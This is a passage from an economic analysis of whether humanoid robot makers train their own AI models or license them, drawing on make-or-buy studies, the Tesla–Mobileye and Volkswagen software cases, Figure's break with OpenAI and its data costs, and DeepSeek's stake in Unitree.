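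- **Industry structure:** In-house building will become rarer if many robot makers share the market and several suppliers compete for them. It will persist if a few large robot makers dominate or suppliers are scarce.
- **Oversight:** Rules that bind only rented models will shift a few close decisions towards building, without being the main reason for them.

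## What other industries show about making and buying

Economists have tested these theories mainly on physical parts, often car parts. The results support the prediction that robot makers will build the software closest to the machine. They provide less evidence about large general-purpose models, because few of the tests involve a supplier that knows far more about the technology than its customer. Carmakers have faced that situation with driver-assistance software and have responded in different ways.

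### Car parts, aircraft parts and airline routes

Monteverde and Teece (1982), in *Supplier Switching Costs and Vertical Integration in the Automobile Industry*, studied how Ford and General Motors chose which components to make. They expected know-how to matter most, because a supplier that helps develop a part before production gains the kind of head start Williamson described.

Monteverde and Teece studied 133 make-or-buy decisions about car components from 1976, according to Novak and Eppinger's *Sourcing By Design* (2000). They used the engineering hours needed to design a component as a stand-in for know-how and ran a probit regression, which estimates how each feature of a component changes the probability that the carmaker produces it. Carmakers were more likely to make the components that took more engineering. Monteverde and Teece attribute this pattern to the "exploitable first-mover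 advantage" that suppliers would otherwise gain, in a conclusion reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *Vertical integration to prevent exploitation by suppliers* (2022).

A 1989 study by Scott Masten and colleagues separated know-how, measured by engineering hours, from specialised equipment and found that only know-how had a significant effect on whether companies made parts themselves. That fits Jayaraj's view that the expensive part of adopting a robot model is learning how it fails on a particular machine. But Novak and Eppinger object that engineering hours measure the amount of work a part needs but not the kind. Engineers can spend a long time simplifying a part, and a simpler part is easier to buy.

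Masten had also studied aerospace parts in 1984, again with a probit regression. *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* (Lafontaine and Slade, 2007) lists the results. Firms were significantly more likely to make parts themselves when the parts were highly specialised or complex, while the importance of having the two plants close together had no significant effect. Masten also tested specialisation and complexity in combination, which is what matters in theory, since a specialised part causes little trouble if a contract can cover everything that might happen to it.

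Novak and Eppinger measured complexity more directly. They followed eight luxury cars from companies in Japan, Europe and the United States between 1980 and 1995, and interviewed more than 1,000 people. For each car they scored seven systems, including the engine, brakes and suspension, on features such as the number of moving parts and how new the design was. On average, the companies made 37 percent of a system's components themselves, and they made significantly more when the system was complex.

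Cause and effect could run in either direction, because a company that already makes its own suspension may feel free to design a complicated one. Novak and Eppinger therefore looked for influences on complexity that should not affect sourcing directly, such as the car's performance goals. They tested whether hidden influences on complexity were distorting the result and found no sign of it. The approach still assumes that performance goals don't affect sourcing directly, but a carmaker that competes on performance may want to keep its engine in-house for that reason alone. Their finding that union agreements encourage in-house production is weaker, because the union variable could be positive only for components that a company already made.

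Jointly trained networks such as those in Figure's Helix are complex in Novak and Eppinger's sense, so the result favours building them in-house. It gives a robot maker less reason to build its own planning model if that model communicates in text.

However, Novak and Eppinger studied who manufactured the parts, not who designed them. They cite research by Clark and Fujimoto in which suppliers developed the parts in 67 percent of Japanese projects and 16 percent of American ones. The Japanese carmakers also had lower costs and shorter development times, which Clark and Fujimoto attributed partly to the suppliers' involvement. Independent firms can evidently coordinate closely on a complicated machine.

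The airline industry offers a cleaner test, because airlines don't control the weather. Large American airlines subcontract some routes to regional carriers, only some of which they own. In *Adaptation and Vertical Integration in the Airline Industry*, Forbes and Lederman (2009) found that airlines were more likely to use carriers they owned on routes with bad weather, where schedules need frequent changes. They were also more likely to do so on routes closely connected to the rest of their network, where a poor decision about a change does more harm. Airlines do choose where to fly, but owning a regional carrier can't cause bad weather. Similarly, a firm whose robots work in homes, where people keep moving things, would have more reason to own the software it has to keep revising than a firm whose robots weld at a fixed station.

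### Which theory has the most support

Lafontaine and Slade found the evidence for transaction-cost theory overwhelming in manufacturers' decisions about whether to make their own inputs. The table below summarises their counts and adds possible equivalents in robotics.

| Feature of the input | Possible equivalent in robotics | Effect on in-house production |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised equipment | Cameras and computers chosen for one model | Positive in all five studies, significantly in three |
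| Specialised know-how | Experience of how one model fails on one robot | Positive and significant in six of seven studies; the exception concerned retailing |
| Need for supply at a precise time | Updates needed before a robot can return to work | Positive in all four studies, significantly in three |
| Nearness of supplier and buyer | Technicians working beside the robots | Inconclusive |
| Complexity | Networks trained together | Positive in most of eight studies |
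| Uncertainty | Frequent changes to the robot's design or tasks | Positive and significant in three of four studies |

The evidence was weaker for Grossman and Hart's theory, in which ownership matters because it affects how much each side invests. Few studies had tested it directly by 2007. Lafontaine and Slade found that data on manufacturers and their suppliers usually supported transaction-cost theory where the two theories disagreed. Grossman and Hart's theory had more support in franchising and retailing, where companies were less likely to own an outlet if its success depended heavily on the local operator's effort.

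One of the exceptions among manufacturers comes from a 2005 study by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, which found that British manufacturers integrated more when the buyer's industry was research-intensive but less when the supplier's was. Lafontaine and Slade describe this as very supportive of Grossman and Hart's theory. A frontier lab is an extremely research-intensive supplier, so the British result suggests that robot makers will tend to buy the layer that interprets scenes and language. This is only one study, and it predates foundation models, but it matches the robot maker's position better than the studies of car parts do.

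The car evidence also depends on who gains more from investing. Novak and Eppinger cite Michael Whinston's argument that Grossman and Hart's theory can explain the Monteverde and Teece result only if the carmaker's investment in skills brings higher returns than the supplier's. They consider this reasonable for cars, because a carmaker can bring in another supplier, while a supplier can't easily find another car that would use what it has learned. A model supplier is in a better position, because much of what it learns about recognising objects or following instructions is useful for other robots.

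Even so, building one layer could make a firm more likely to build the next. Novak and Stern found that in the luxury-car industry, a company's decision whether to make or buy one system affected its decisions about others, particularly when coordination was important but hard to monitor. A robot maker that has trained its own movement policy already has the engineers, computers and recordings it would need to work on the language layer. Predictions that treat each layer separately may therefore underestimate how many layers some firms will build.

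Firms also split a single activity between contractors and their own staff. Lafontaine and Slade describe a study by Pierre Azoulay in which drug companies outsourced clinical trials that mainly produced data and kept in-house the trials that also produced new knowledge. A robot maker could similarly pay contractors to record people folding laundry while its own staff investigated why a robot had dropped a plate.

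Market power has less support as a motive for integration. Joskow (2010), in *Vertical Integration*, found little evidence that firms integrate to escape a supplier's market power or to gain their own. Stigler's German steel companies may therefore be a poor guide to how buyers usually behave. It is harder to say what this means for a market where only a few labs can train the best models.

These studies have serious limits. Researchers often measured specialisation by asking managers to rate it, and the managers' answers may have reflected decisions the firm had already made. Most studies also tested each influence separately and counted long-term contracts as market purchases. Because the results agreed so consistently, Lafontaine and Slade suspected that journals preferred papers that confirmed the theory.

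Lafontaine and Slade's review deliberately leaves out economies of scale, which is its largest gap for robotics. It therefore cannot show how many robots a firm must sell before training its own model pays off, and training costs are probably the biggest obstacle to building one. The review is also of limited use for judging safety, because it based its conclusion that integration usually benefits consumers as well as firms on outcomes such as prices, costs and investment. A merger could lower the price of a robot and still remove an outside check on the robot's behaviour.

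### Tesla and Mobileye

Driver-assistance software is the closest precedent for a robot model because it also interprets camera images and controls a heavy machine near people. Mobileye, an Israeli company, supplied the vision chip and image-recognition software for the first version of Tesla's Autopilot, which Tesla activated in October 2015. In May 2016, a driver using Autopilot in Florida died when his car hit a truck crossing the highway. Mobileye announced in July that it would stop supplying Tesla after the current generation of its chip.

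The companies gave different reasons for the split. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said Mobileye was developing its technology too slowly because it had to support hundreds of models for other carmakers. Tesla later said that when Mobileye learned Tesla planned to develop its own vision system, it tried to make Tesla stop, pay more and commit to using Mobileye's products in future cars. If Tesla's account is accurate, this is close to a textbook case of hold-up.

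Mobileye said the disagreement was about safety. Its chairman, Amnon Shashua, told Reuters in September 2016 that Tesla was taking too many risks with a system that was not designed to handle every possible crash. Mobileye then said it had objected in May 2015 to hands-free use of Autopilot, and that Musk had assured Shashua that drivers would have to keep their hands on the wheel. According to Mobileye, Tesla anyway released a version that allowed hands-free driving. Mobileye also denied that Tesla's in-house project had caused the split.

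Both accounts could be partly true. Mobileye had commercial reasons to resent a customer that was learning to do without it, and it complained publicly only after the relationship had ended. It also had reason to care about safety, because it sold similar technology to many carmakers, and an accident in one customer's car could damage its reputation with all of them. A company that supplies models to many robot makers would have the same incentive.

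By its own account, Mobileye was a weak safety check. It noticed the problem and raised it with Tesla's chief executive, but kept supplying chips after Tesla went ahead. The car in the fatal crash contained Mobileye's technology. Mobileye could refuse to sell more chips, but that would not change how Tesla used the ones already on the road, and it would end whatever influence Mobileye still had. A supplier that has licensed its model weights to a robot maker is in much the same position, unlike one that hosts the model remotely.

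Tesla's split with its supplier Mobileye did remove a well-informed critic. Mobileye says it raised the issue of hands-free driving about a year before the Florida crash. In 2017, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Autopilot's design had let the driver disengage from driving for long periods. Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the controls that keep drivers attentive, after an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. By its own account, Mobileye had raised the risk more than eight years earlier, but it had less power than the regulator to make Tesla change anything.

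Moving in-house also had a more immediate drawback. When Tesla began building cars with new hardware and its own vision software in October 2016, they at first lacked some features of the older cars, including automatic emergency braking. Tesla restored these features through later updates. They were missing because Tesla had replaced a mature product with a new one, which would have happened even if Mobileye had never raised a concern. A robot maker that changes models could face the same problem, whether it builds the new model or buys it from another supplier.

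### Volkswagen's return to suppliers

Tesla delivered only about 76,000 cars in 2016, so its sales that year don't explain why it chose to build rather than buy. It expected to grow quickly, and it could collect driving data from cars it had already sold. Volkswagen sells roughly 9 million vehicles a year and had a much stronger case for building on volume alone. In 2019, it planned to increase the in-house share of its cars' software from less than 10 percent to at least 60 percent by 2025. It set up a software company the following year and later named it Cariad.

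Late software from Cariad, Volkswagen's software unit, delayed two important electric models, Porsche's Macan and Audi's Q6 e-tron. Cariad also reported operating losses of more than €2 billion in each of 2022, 2023 and 2024. Volkswagen increasingly turned to other firms. In 2023, it agreed to buy a stake in the Chinese carmaker Xpeng and develop cars with it. In 2024, it formed a joint venture with the American carmaker Rivian to develop the electronics and software for future cars, and committed up to $5.8 billion to the deal. It also expanded its work with Mobileye on automated driving.

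The case fits Coase's point that a firm's costs rise when it takes on dissimilar activities. Volkswagen knew how to mass-produce cars, but it also had to coordinate software across several brands with their own engineers and schedules. A break-even calculation based on volume leaves out this problem, because it assumes that a firm with enough money can build a usable model.

Volkswagen stayed involved in developing its software, through the venture it co-owns with Rivian and through Cariad's continued work on automated driving with the parts supplier Bosch. Much of Cariad's trouble also concerned the software that connects a car's many functions, so its losses should not be treated as the cost of a failed driving model. Volkswagen's experience does show that a large manufacturer can spend billions on in-house software and still need outside help. A robot maker's announcement that it will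 build its own model is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed.

### Licensed driving systems

Carmakers had several ways to buy driving software by 2025. Mobileye sold chips and software together, while Nvidia supplied computers and worked with Mercedes-Benz on the driving software. Nissan announced in April 2025 that it would use software from the British start-up Wayve in its driver-assistance system from fiscal year 2027. Wayve trains a neural network to drive from sensor data and aims to make it work in many kinds of car, much as Skild AI hopes to do with robots.

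Tesla had also said it was willing to license its driving software, but by late 2025 it had not announced a deal with another carmaker. Possible reasons include cost and the work of fitting the software to other cars. Teece's theory suggests that carmakers may also be reluctant to depend on a direct competitor for an important part of their product. Volkswagen's deals with Xpeng and Rivian show that carmakers sometimes accept this dependence, at least when they receive shares or joint control.

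Self-driving taxis have been harder to develop than driver assistance. Ford and Volkswagen withdrew their support from Argo AI in 2022, and the company closed. In December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business of its subsidiary Cruise and moved the technical work into driver assistance for ordinary cars. Owning a developer therefore doesn't permanently settle whether a company makes or buys its technology. An owner can lose patience before the technology earns anything, and a robot maker with less money than General Motors would probably lose patience sooner.

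Driving software only partly fits Stigler's prediction about growing industries. Specialists sell it to many carmakers, but Tesla has kept building its own. If robotics develops the same way, a few determined robot makers will train their own models and a larger number will buy or share them. The effect on safety oversight would depend heavily on how many robots are sold by the firms that train their own.

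### Limits of the comparison

Driving is one main task, done on roads with shared rules and markings. Mobileye could object to a specific use of its product because everyone understood roughly what it was for. A general-purpose robot might wash dishes, carry boxes and help someone out of bed in the same afternoon, so the supplier of its model would find it harder to specify every unsafe use in advance or to notice one.

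Road vehicles also have dedicated regulators. European authorities approve new types of vehicle before sale, while American carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator can order a recall later. Since 2021, the American regulator has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Tesla was subject to regulation whether it bought its vision software or wrote it, which limited how much oversight it lost by leaving its supplier. A robot maker that leaves its supplier could lose a larger share of its outside scrutiny if no regulator collects comparable reports about its robots.

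Accidents are also easier to count on public roads than in private homes. The police attend serious crashes, insurers investigate claims, and other drivers witness them. If a robot injures someone in a home, there may be no public record unless the injured person complains or the law requires a report. The robot maker would then hold most of the evidence, including the recordings needed to work out whether its model was at fault.

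## Which robot makers build their models and which buy them

Nearly all the humanoid makers that have described their software build the part that handles balance and walking themselves. For the layers above it, some rent a model, some adapt open weights and a few train their own. Figure has tried all three in under three years, first working with OpenAI, then adapting an open-weight model, and finally training one from random weights. It has also disclosed more about its spending than most of its rivals, so its choices can be tested against the break-even formula.

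### Figure leaves OpenAI

In February 2024, Figure raised $675 million, partly from OpenAI's start-up fund, and the two companies agreed to develop models for humanoids together. Figure had reason to expect that OpenAI might one day compete with it. The same fund had led a financing round for 1X, another humanoid maker, in 2023, and Fortune noted at the time of the Figure deal that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had hinted at a renewed interest in robotics.

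Figure and OpenAI worked together on language models for robots for about a year, according to Sourcery's 2026 interview *Brett Adcock, CEO of Figure*. Figure's second robot, Figure 02, used OpenAI's models for speech and vision. On 4 February 2025, Adcock ended the agreement in a post on X, which the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog reproduced. He wrote that Figure had made a "major breakthrough" in robot AI and would show it within 30 days. Figure released its first Helix model later that month.

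Adcock has added to his explanation over time. In February 2025 he gave an engineering reason, saying Figure could no more outsource its AI than its hardware. Two days after the announcement, in a post quoted by The Decoder, he called language models the "smallest piece of the puzzle" because they were becoming both smarter and more interchangeable. He said it was harder to design models that control a robot at high speed. By 2026 he was also saying that his team had been "running circles around OpenAI" and that OpenAI had itself become interested in robotics. He told Sourcery that a firm without its own model is at the mercy of a vendor whose code it may be unable to test or patch.

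Jayaraj makes the same point about patching for factory robots, and transaction-cost theory supports it. The point about interchangeable language models is odder, because interchangeability is normally a reason to buy. A buyer can switch between suppliers, which should keep the price low. In a sense Figure did buy, since the first Helix used another developer's free, open-weight VLM for scenes and language. Figure put its own effort into movement, which is roughly the split that transaction-cost theory implies.

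OpenAI does not appear to have given a public account of the break, and neither company published a comparison of their models, so there is no way to check Adcock's claim that OpenAI's were worse. Outside reporting supports what he later said about rivalry. McKay wrote at the time, in *Figure AI Ends OpenAI Partnership to Focus on In-House Robot Intelligence*, that OpenAI was exploring its own humanoid robots, and OpenAI had applied for a trademark covering them a few days before the split.

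### What Figure spends on data, and what it has to show for it

Figure trained the first Helix on about 500 hours of robot recordings. The dataset behind Helix 2.5, called Index, is much larger and consists of videos that ordinary people make of themselves cooking, cleaning and working, and upload through an app for money. When Figure announced Index, about 44,000 people were contributing each week and the app was receiving 30 minutes of video every second.

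By October 2026 the rate at which Figure collected video had reached 81 minutes a second, or about 117,000 hours a day, according to 东方财富网's *Figure大会透露未来路线* (2026), a Chinese report on a staff meeting that Figure filmed and released. Koetsier's *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* (2026) put the number of weekly contributors at 210,000. Adcock told the staff meeting that data was costing the company $8.1 million a week, which works out to about $10 for each hour of video. Each usable hour must cost more, because Figure throws out poor, fraudulent and repetitive recordings.

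Figure's main evidence that the data works is the trial in 30 unfamiliar homes, where pretraining on Index raised the success rate from 8 percent to 56 percent. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) gives the starting rate as 9 percent. The result is more convincing because, according to 爱范儿, the evaluation was blind and no chore in the test made up more than 1.9 percent of the Index data, so the robots had not simply practiced one chore at length.

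Adcock (2026) also posted four hours of footage from the homes, which is better evidence than an edited launch video. But a robot that fails 44 percent of the time is far from ready to sell. Adcock's own standard for a home robot is seven to ten hours of work a day with no failures and no human help.

A second experiment probably matters more for the spending. 华尔街见闻 reports that Figure trained four models on subsets of Index, the largest with eight times as much data as the smallest, and kept everything else the same. Each doubling of the data reduced the model's error in predicting the next movement by a regular amount. Figure used the smaller runs to forecast the largest model's error before training it, and missed by 0.54 percent of the whole range. A company that can forecast the effect of more data can plan to buy more. But the forecast covers only prediction error, and a drop in that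 error may not lead to many more made beds.

### Putting the spending into the break-even formula

Figure spends $8.1 million a week on data, or about $421 million a year. In the toy model in the section on economic theory, which uses invented numbers, an in-house model saves $2,500 per robot compared with a licensed one. At that saving, Figure would have to sell about 168,000 robots a year to cover its data bill.

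Koetsier reported in November 2026 that Figure had built its 1,000th Figure 03, its current robot. The hypothetical saving makes little difference at that volume. If Figure sold 1,000 robots a year, its model would have to save $421,000 on each of them. The required saving per robot falls to about $42,000 at 10,000 robots a year, about $4,200 at 100,000, and $421 at a million.

This calculation leaves out staff and computing, which are large costs. When Figure announced Index, it said it would spend over $1 billion on data and computing in the following twelve months. If the yearly cost is $1 billion, the break-even is 400,000 robots.

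This calculation may also overstate Figure's annual cost, because recordings remain useful for more than a year. If Figure collected data for one year, stopped, and used it for four, the cost would be about $105 million a year and the break-even about 42,000 robots. But Figure does not plan to do that, and Adcock expects its data spending over the next twelve months to exceed what most robotics companies have raised in their entire history. Current sales cannot explain the decision under either calculation.

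### Other explanations for Figure's choice

Figure may expect to become very large. Adcock told Sourcery that Figure would build thousands of robots in 2026 and eventually a million a year. Suppose Figure spent $421 million a year on data for four years and then stopped. If it then either failed or sold a million robots a year for four years, still saving $2,500 on each, it would need just over a one-in-six chance of success to break even, ignoring interest. Someone who believes in the humanoid market could accept those odds, although computing costs would raise the chance of success needed.

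Still, a firm that expects the same sales could rent a model now and start building its own when those sales arrive. High expected sales justify spending early only if a late starter could not catch up. Adcock evidently believes a late starter could not catch up on data. It is less clear that he's right, because video of people folding towels is not specific to any one robot. NVIDIA, which supplies robot models as well as chips, pretrained models on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person human video and found a scaling law much like Figure's. In NVIDIA's tests, the robots' average task completion also rose with the amount of video. Figure now takes in almost six times as much video each day as NVIDIA's largest set contains, so it has a big lead in quantity, but a well-funded supplier could also pay people to film themselves.

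A supplier might even get more out of such video. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes experiments in which a model learned part of a job from robot data and the rest from video of people. In one, the robot data covered placing eggs in cartons, and only the human video showed how to sort them by colour. The model became better at using human video as its earlier robot training covered more tasks, places and kinds of robot. A supplier with many customers would have more of that variety than Figure, which trains for its own humanoids.

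Robot makers may also build their own models to attract investors. Sacra's *Figure AI*, an investor profile, records a valuation of $2.6 billion in February 2024 and $39 billion in September 2025, seven months after the break with OpenAI. The rise is about 86 times Figure's annual data bill. If even 2 percent of it came from owning the model, the in-house strategy would have added more to Figure's valuation than a year of data costs. Nobody can isolate that share, and investors were putting large sums into the whole field. According to Reuters figures in The Business Times' *China's robot makers have mastered the moves* (2026), robotics and embodied AI companies in China raised 93.5 billion yuan ($14.1 billion) in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier. One consultant told Reuters that robot makers had decided the profit "won't come from the hardware but from the brain".

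Investors' money certainly made the decision affordable. Figure had over $2 billion in cash in November 2026, enough to pay for data at the October rate for nearly five years if it had no other expenses.

Fear of a rival supplier explains Figure's departure from OpenAI reasonably well, but it does not explain Index. Once Figure had downloaded an open-weight VLM, no supplier could watch its robots, raise its fee or cut it off, and it could have kept adapting free models. Something else must have persuaded it to pay for pretraining as well, and the obvious candidate is performance. If no model on the market can make a humanoid useful in a stranger's home, Figure has nothing suitable to license at any price. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because Figure hasn't published a test of Helix 2.5 against the best outside model.

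The two decisions therefore seem to have different causes. In 2025 Figure's supplier was becoming a competitor, and replacing it with a free substitute cost little. In 2026 Figure spent a great deal of investors' money betting on future sales and the value of data. Make-or-buy economics explains the first decision better than the second.

### The other robot makers

The table below covers nine firms. It separates balance from hand and arm movement because several suppliers sell a vision-language-action model (VLA), which handles movement and scene interpretation together. The last column gives the date of the most recent evidence, since robot makers change their software quickly.

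| Robot maker | Balance and walking | Arm and hand movement | Scenes and language | Overall | Evidence up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | Builds | Builds | Builds; adapted open weights until Helix 2.5 | Builds | November 2026 |
| Tesla | Builds | Builds | Builds, but a prototype spoke through xAI's Grok | Mostly builds | Early 2026 |
| XPeng | Builds | Builds | Builds; starting weights unclear | Builds | November 2025 |
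| 1X | Builds | Builds on a pretrained video model | Builds on a pretrained video model | Mixes | January 2026 |
| Unitree | Builds | Adapts open weights | Adapts open weights; agreement with DeepSeek | Mixes | August 2026 |
| UBTech | Builds | Builds | Adapts DeepSeek's open weights | Mixes | March 2025 |
| Boston Dynamics | Builds | With Toyota Research Institute and Google DeepMind | With Google DeepMind | Mixes | January 2026 |
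| Apptronik | Builds | With Google DeepMind | With Google DeepMind | Mixes | 2025 |
| Weave Robotics | Not needed; its laundry robot is stationary | Physical Intelligence | Physical Intelligence | Buys | Early 2026 |

Tesla and XPeng are carmakers that came to humanoids with their own driving software, chips and training computers. Tesla says its Optimus robot shares its approach to AI with the company's cars. But a prototype filmed in September 2025 answered questions using Grok, a model from xAI. Elon Musk ran both Tesla and xAI, and in January 2026 Tesla agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI. Musk could probably settle a dispute between the two companies much as he would settle one inside Tesla, although they have different shareholders and an outsider would call xAI a supplier.

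XPeng introduced a second-generation VLA in November 2025 and said its Iron humanoid would run on the company's own chips. It also named Volkswagen, whose own software effort had gone badly, as the first outside customer for the driving version. XPeng is thus on its way to becoming a supplier.

OpenAI's fund has invested in 1X, but 1X does not appear to be an OpenAI customer. It trains its own movement models, and in January 2026 it described one that starts as a video generator pretrained on web footage and then learns from human and robot recordings. In March 2025 it also showed its robot tidying a home with a policy built on GR00T, NVIDIA's open-weight robot model. Many companies that train their own models presumably also try out other companies' models, and a table with one entry per layer does not show this.

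UBTech, a Chinese maker of factory humanoids, worked with Baidu's language model in 2024. A year later it said it had built a reasoning model for its robots on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. UBTech could make this change without negotiating with anyone because it was downloading the weights.

### Specialist suppliers and partnerships

Google DeepMind has the best-known customers. It announced a partnership with Apptronik, a humanoid maker in Texas, in December 2024, and adapted its Gemini Robotics model to Apptronik's Apollo robot. Google also invested in Apptronik's 2025 funding round. In January 2026 Boston Dynamics, which belongs to Hyundai, agreed to use Gemini Robotics models in its Atlas humanoid. Boston Dynamics had already been working with Toyota Research Institute on Atlas's ability to handle objects.

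Robot makers with money and ambitious sales plans don't always build their own models. Boston Dynamics has made legged robots for decades, and its parent company, Hyundai, could afford to train a model, but Boston Dynamics went to Google for one. Hyundai plans a factory able to produce 30,000 robots a year by 2028.

Physical Intelligence sells only the model. It has published weights for some of its VLAs and works with smaller robot makers, including Weave Robotics, whose machine folds laundry, and Ultra, whose machines pack online orders. Firms of that size have no realistic prospect of selling 40,000 robots a year, so by the break-even formula they are better off renting a model than building one. Skild AI reported about $30 million in revenue for 2025, compared with the $1.4 billion it raised in its latest round. Investors in the specialists are betting on future sales as much as Figure's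 investors are.

NVIDIA makes its money from chips, so it can give GR00T away and still profit when a robot maker trains or runs the model on NVIDIA hardware. It has also invested in Figure, so it can profit from a robot maker that doesn't use GR00T.

Companies that specialize in robot intelligence are also appearing in China. The Business Times reports that funding there increasingly goes to them as well as to manufacturers. Stigler expected specialists to appear once an industry had grown large enough to support them, but investors have funded these companies before robot sales could support them.

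### DeepSeek's stake in Unitree

Unitree, based in Hangzhou, sells inexpensive humanoid and four-legged robots. When it listed its shares in Shanghai in August 2026, one of the buyers was DeepSeek, the Hangzhou lab whose open-weight language models became famous in 2025. DeepSeek paid 141 million yuan (about $21 million).

DeepSeek owns only about 0.23 percent of Unitree, according to *梁文锋，为什么投王兴兴？* (宋, 2026). The 2.31 percent given in some reports is its share of the newly issued stock. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, still controls 65 percent of the votes, and DeepSeek has no known seat on the board. However, DeepSeek committed to holding its shares for 36 months, while similar investors usually accept 12.

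The commercial terms matter more than the shares. 鞭牛士Bianews' *DeepSeek投资宇树科技1.4亿元* (2026), citing the stock exchange filing, reports that Unitree will give DeepSeek preference when buying model training and technical services, and DeepSeek will give Unitree preference when buying robots. Each can punish bad behaviour by taking its orders elsewhere, which helps make promises believable without a merger. A preference is weaker than an exclusive contract, though, and 宋 found no specific joint project in the public documents. 钛媒体's *宇树科技王兴兴：公司与DeepSeek将在AGI、高性能通用机器人、AI大模型三方面开展重点合作* reports that Wang described the planned cooperation broadly, as research towards general AI, general-purpose robots and large models.

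DeepSeek may not have the kind of model Unitree needs. Its main products are language models, and 鞭牛士Bianews notes that it has published vision-language research but has not built that research into those products. Unitree would mainly be getting help with training rather than a finished model.

Unitree has also set aside 2.02 billion yuan from the share sale to develop its own robot models, about a third of what it raised and 14 times what DeepSeek put in. It built its earlier VLA on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, and according to 宋 it has not yet deployed its own general model on a large scale. Unitree is strong in movement control, which Chinese engineers call the robot's cerebellum, but weak in what they call the brain. For now, it is adapting open weights and funding its own model while also seeking a supplier.

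### How far to trust the firms' descriptions

Nearly everything in the table comes from the robot makers and their suppliers, and Figure's record is a reason to treat it with caution. Adcock's phrase "built entirely in-house" did not accurately describe the first Helix. He also described the 30-home trial as done "without any new training", although Figure had already trained the robots on each chore elsewhere.

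The best-known dispute is over Figure's work for BMW. Adcock had spoken of a fleet of robots at BMW's factory in South Carolina, but Del Rey (2025) reported in Fortune that BMW described something much smaller. Adcock rejected the article, though he later told Sourcery that a "small batch" of robots had gone to BMW. But *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that Figure's robots handled over 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. Both accounts can be true, since a few robots working daily for months will handle a lot of parts.

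Adcock also told staff in October 2026 that a new, larger model had behaved in ways he had never seen from a robot, and he compared it to "baby AGI". According to 东方财富网, he gave no test results. Until Figure publishes some, the remark is better evidence of how Figure wants to be seen than of what the model can do.

The table probably overstates how many firms build the top layer from scratch, because a firm that wants to look independent will stress what it trained and pass over the weights it started from. It may also overstate how much of Google DeepMind's software is running on robots at work, because a firm with a famous partner will announce the partnership even if its engineers have barely begun to use the partner's model. Firms that quietly adapt an open-weight model are probably the most undercounted, since they have the least reason to mention it.

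### Scoring the predictions

The prediction about layers is half right. Every legged robot maker in the table builds its own balance software, and several get help with scenes and language. But the prediction also said that makers would build their own movement software, which is often wrong for hands and arms. Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and Weave work with suppliers whose models interpret the scene and move the arms. A VLA does both jobs in one network, so a customer can't easily rent one and build the other. The split between in-house and supplier software is therefore just above balance, lower than predicted.

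As predicted, open weights have led most firms to adapt existing models. Unitree and UBTech did this, as Figure did at first, and few robot makers have shown that they train a large model from scratch. Figure doesn't fit the prediction, because it had a working system built on open weights and abandoned them, at great expense, while open models were improving.

Sales volume is a poor predictor of which companies build their own models. Unitree said it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, several times Figure's total output of Figure 03s, yet Figure builds its own models while Unitree adapts existing ones. The prediction did allow for expected sales, and Figure expects a million a year. But almost every humanoid maker expects enormous growth, so an exception that broad would make the prediction impossible to disprove. The wording should have required firm orders or factory capacity.

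The evidence is mixed on the prediction that robot makers avoid buying models from rivals. Figure left OpenAI when OpenAI was moving into robots, but Boston Dynamics signed up with Google DeepMind about a year after Google had invested in Apptronik, a direct competitor. Robot makers may worry less about a supplier with a minority stake in a rival than about one that plans to build robots itself. Figure's history fits that explanation, because it accepted OpenAI's money and models in 2024 although OpenAI's fund already backed 1X, another robot maker.

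The prediction about data rights looks weak too. It rested on the assumption that recordings made by a fleet would be the asset most worth competing for. Figure's biggest investment is in video of people, much of it from homes that have never had a robot. Koetsier reports that Figure still takes data from 51 outside producers, though it now gathers more itself than they supply combined. Unitree, which has one of the largest fleets, appears willing to trade its data. According to 鞭牛士Bianews, Unitree provides robots and the physical data they generate in return for priority access to DeepSeek's training services. The full terms are not public, so Unitree may have kept more control than that description implies.

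Two other predictions cannot be tested yet. No humanoid maker in the table has clearly trained its own large model and then gone back to renting one. The industry has not settled into either a few dominant manufacturers or many small ones, so nobody can yet say which structure favours building models.

The last prediction was that rules that apply only to rented models would tip a few close decisions but not be the main reason for any. Adcock has given at least five reasons for leaving OpenAI, and none of them is its usage policies or safety tests. This fits the prediction, but a chief executive would be unlikely to admit that he left a supplier to escape its safety rules.

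## Whether general-purpose models will displace in-house ones

The case for robot makers renting a model instead of building their own became much stronger in autumn 2026. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at spatial problems. A week later, an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked the model to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) calls the fifth attempt astonishingly good.

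If models built for language, code and images can run robots, a robot maker can rent what would otherwise be the most expensive part of its software. The model's developer has already covered much of the cost by selling it to programmers and office workers. The claim that robot makers will build their own models would then be wrong about the layer that interprets scenes and language, which is where frontier labs' tests are most relevant.

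### OpenAI closes its separate robotics team

OpenAI has reorganised its robotics work around this idea. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reported on 13 November that the company had moved its robotics researchers into its main research group and its applied robotics and hardware teams into the division that develops its products. OpenAI told Shao it wanted to speed up its work on robots. At the start of the year, its researchers had expected to build robot models on Sora, OpenAI's video generator, reasoning that a model that produces realistic video must have learned something about physics. They changed their minds when Astra and other general-purpose models turned out to be able to control robots directly.

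Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI probably sees robotics as "no longer a special problem" but as one more use for a general model, like coding or legal work.

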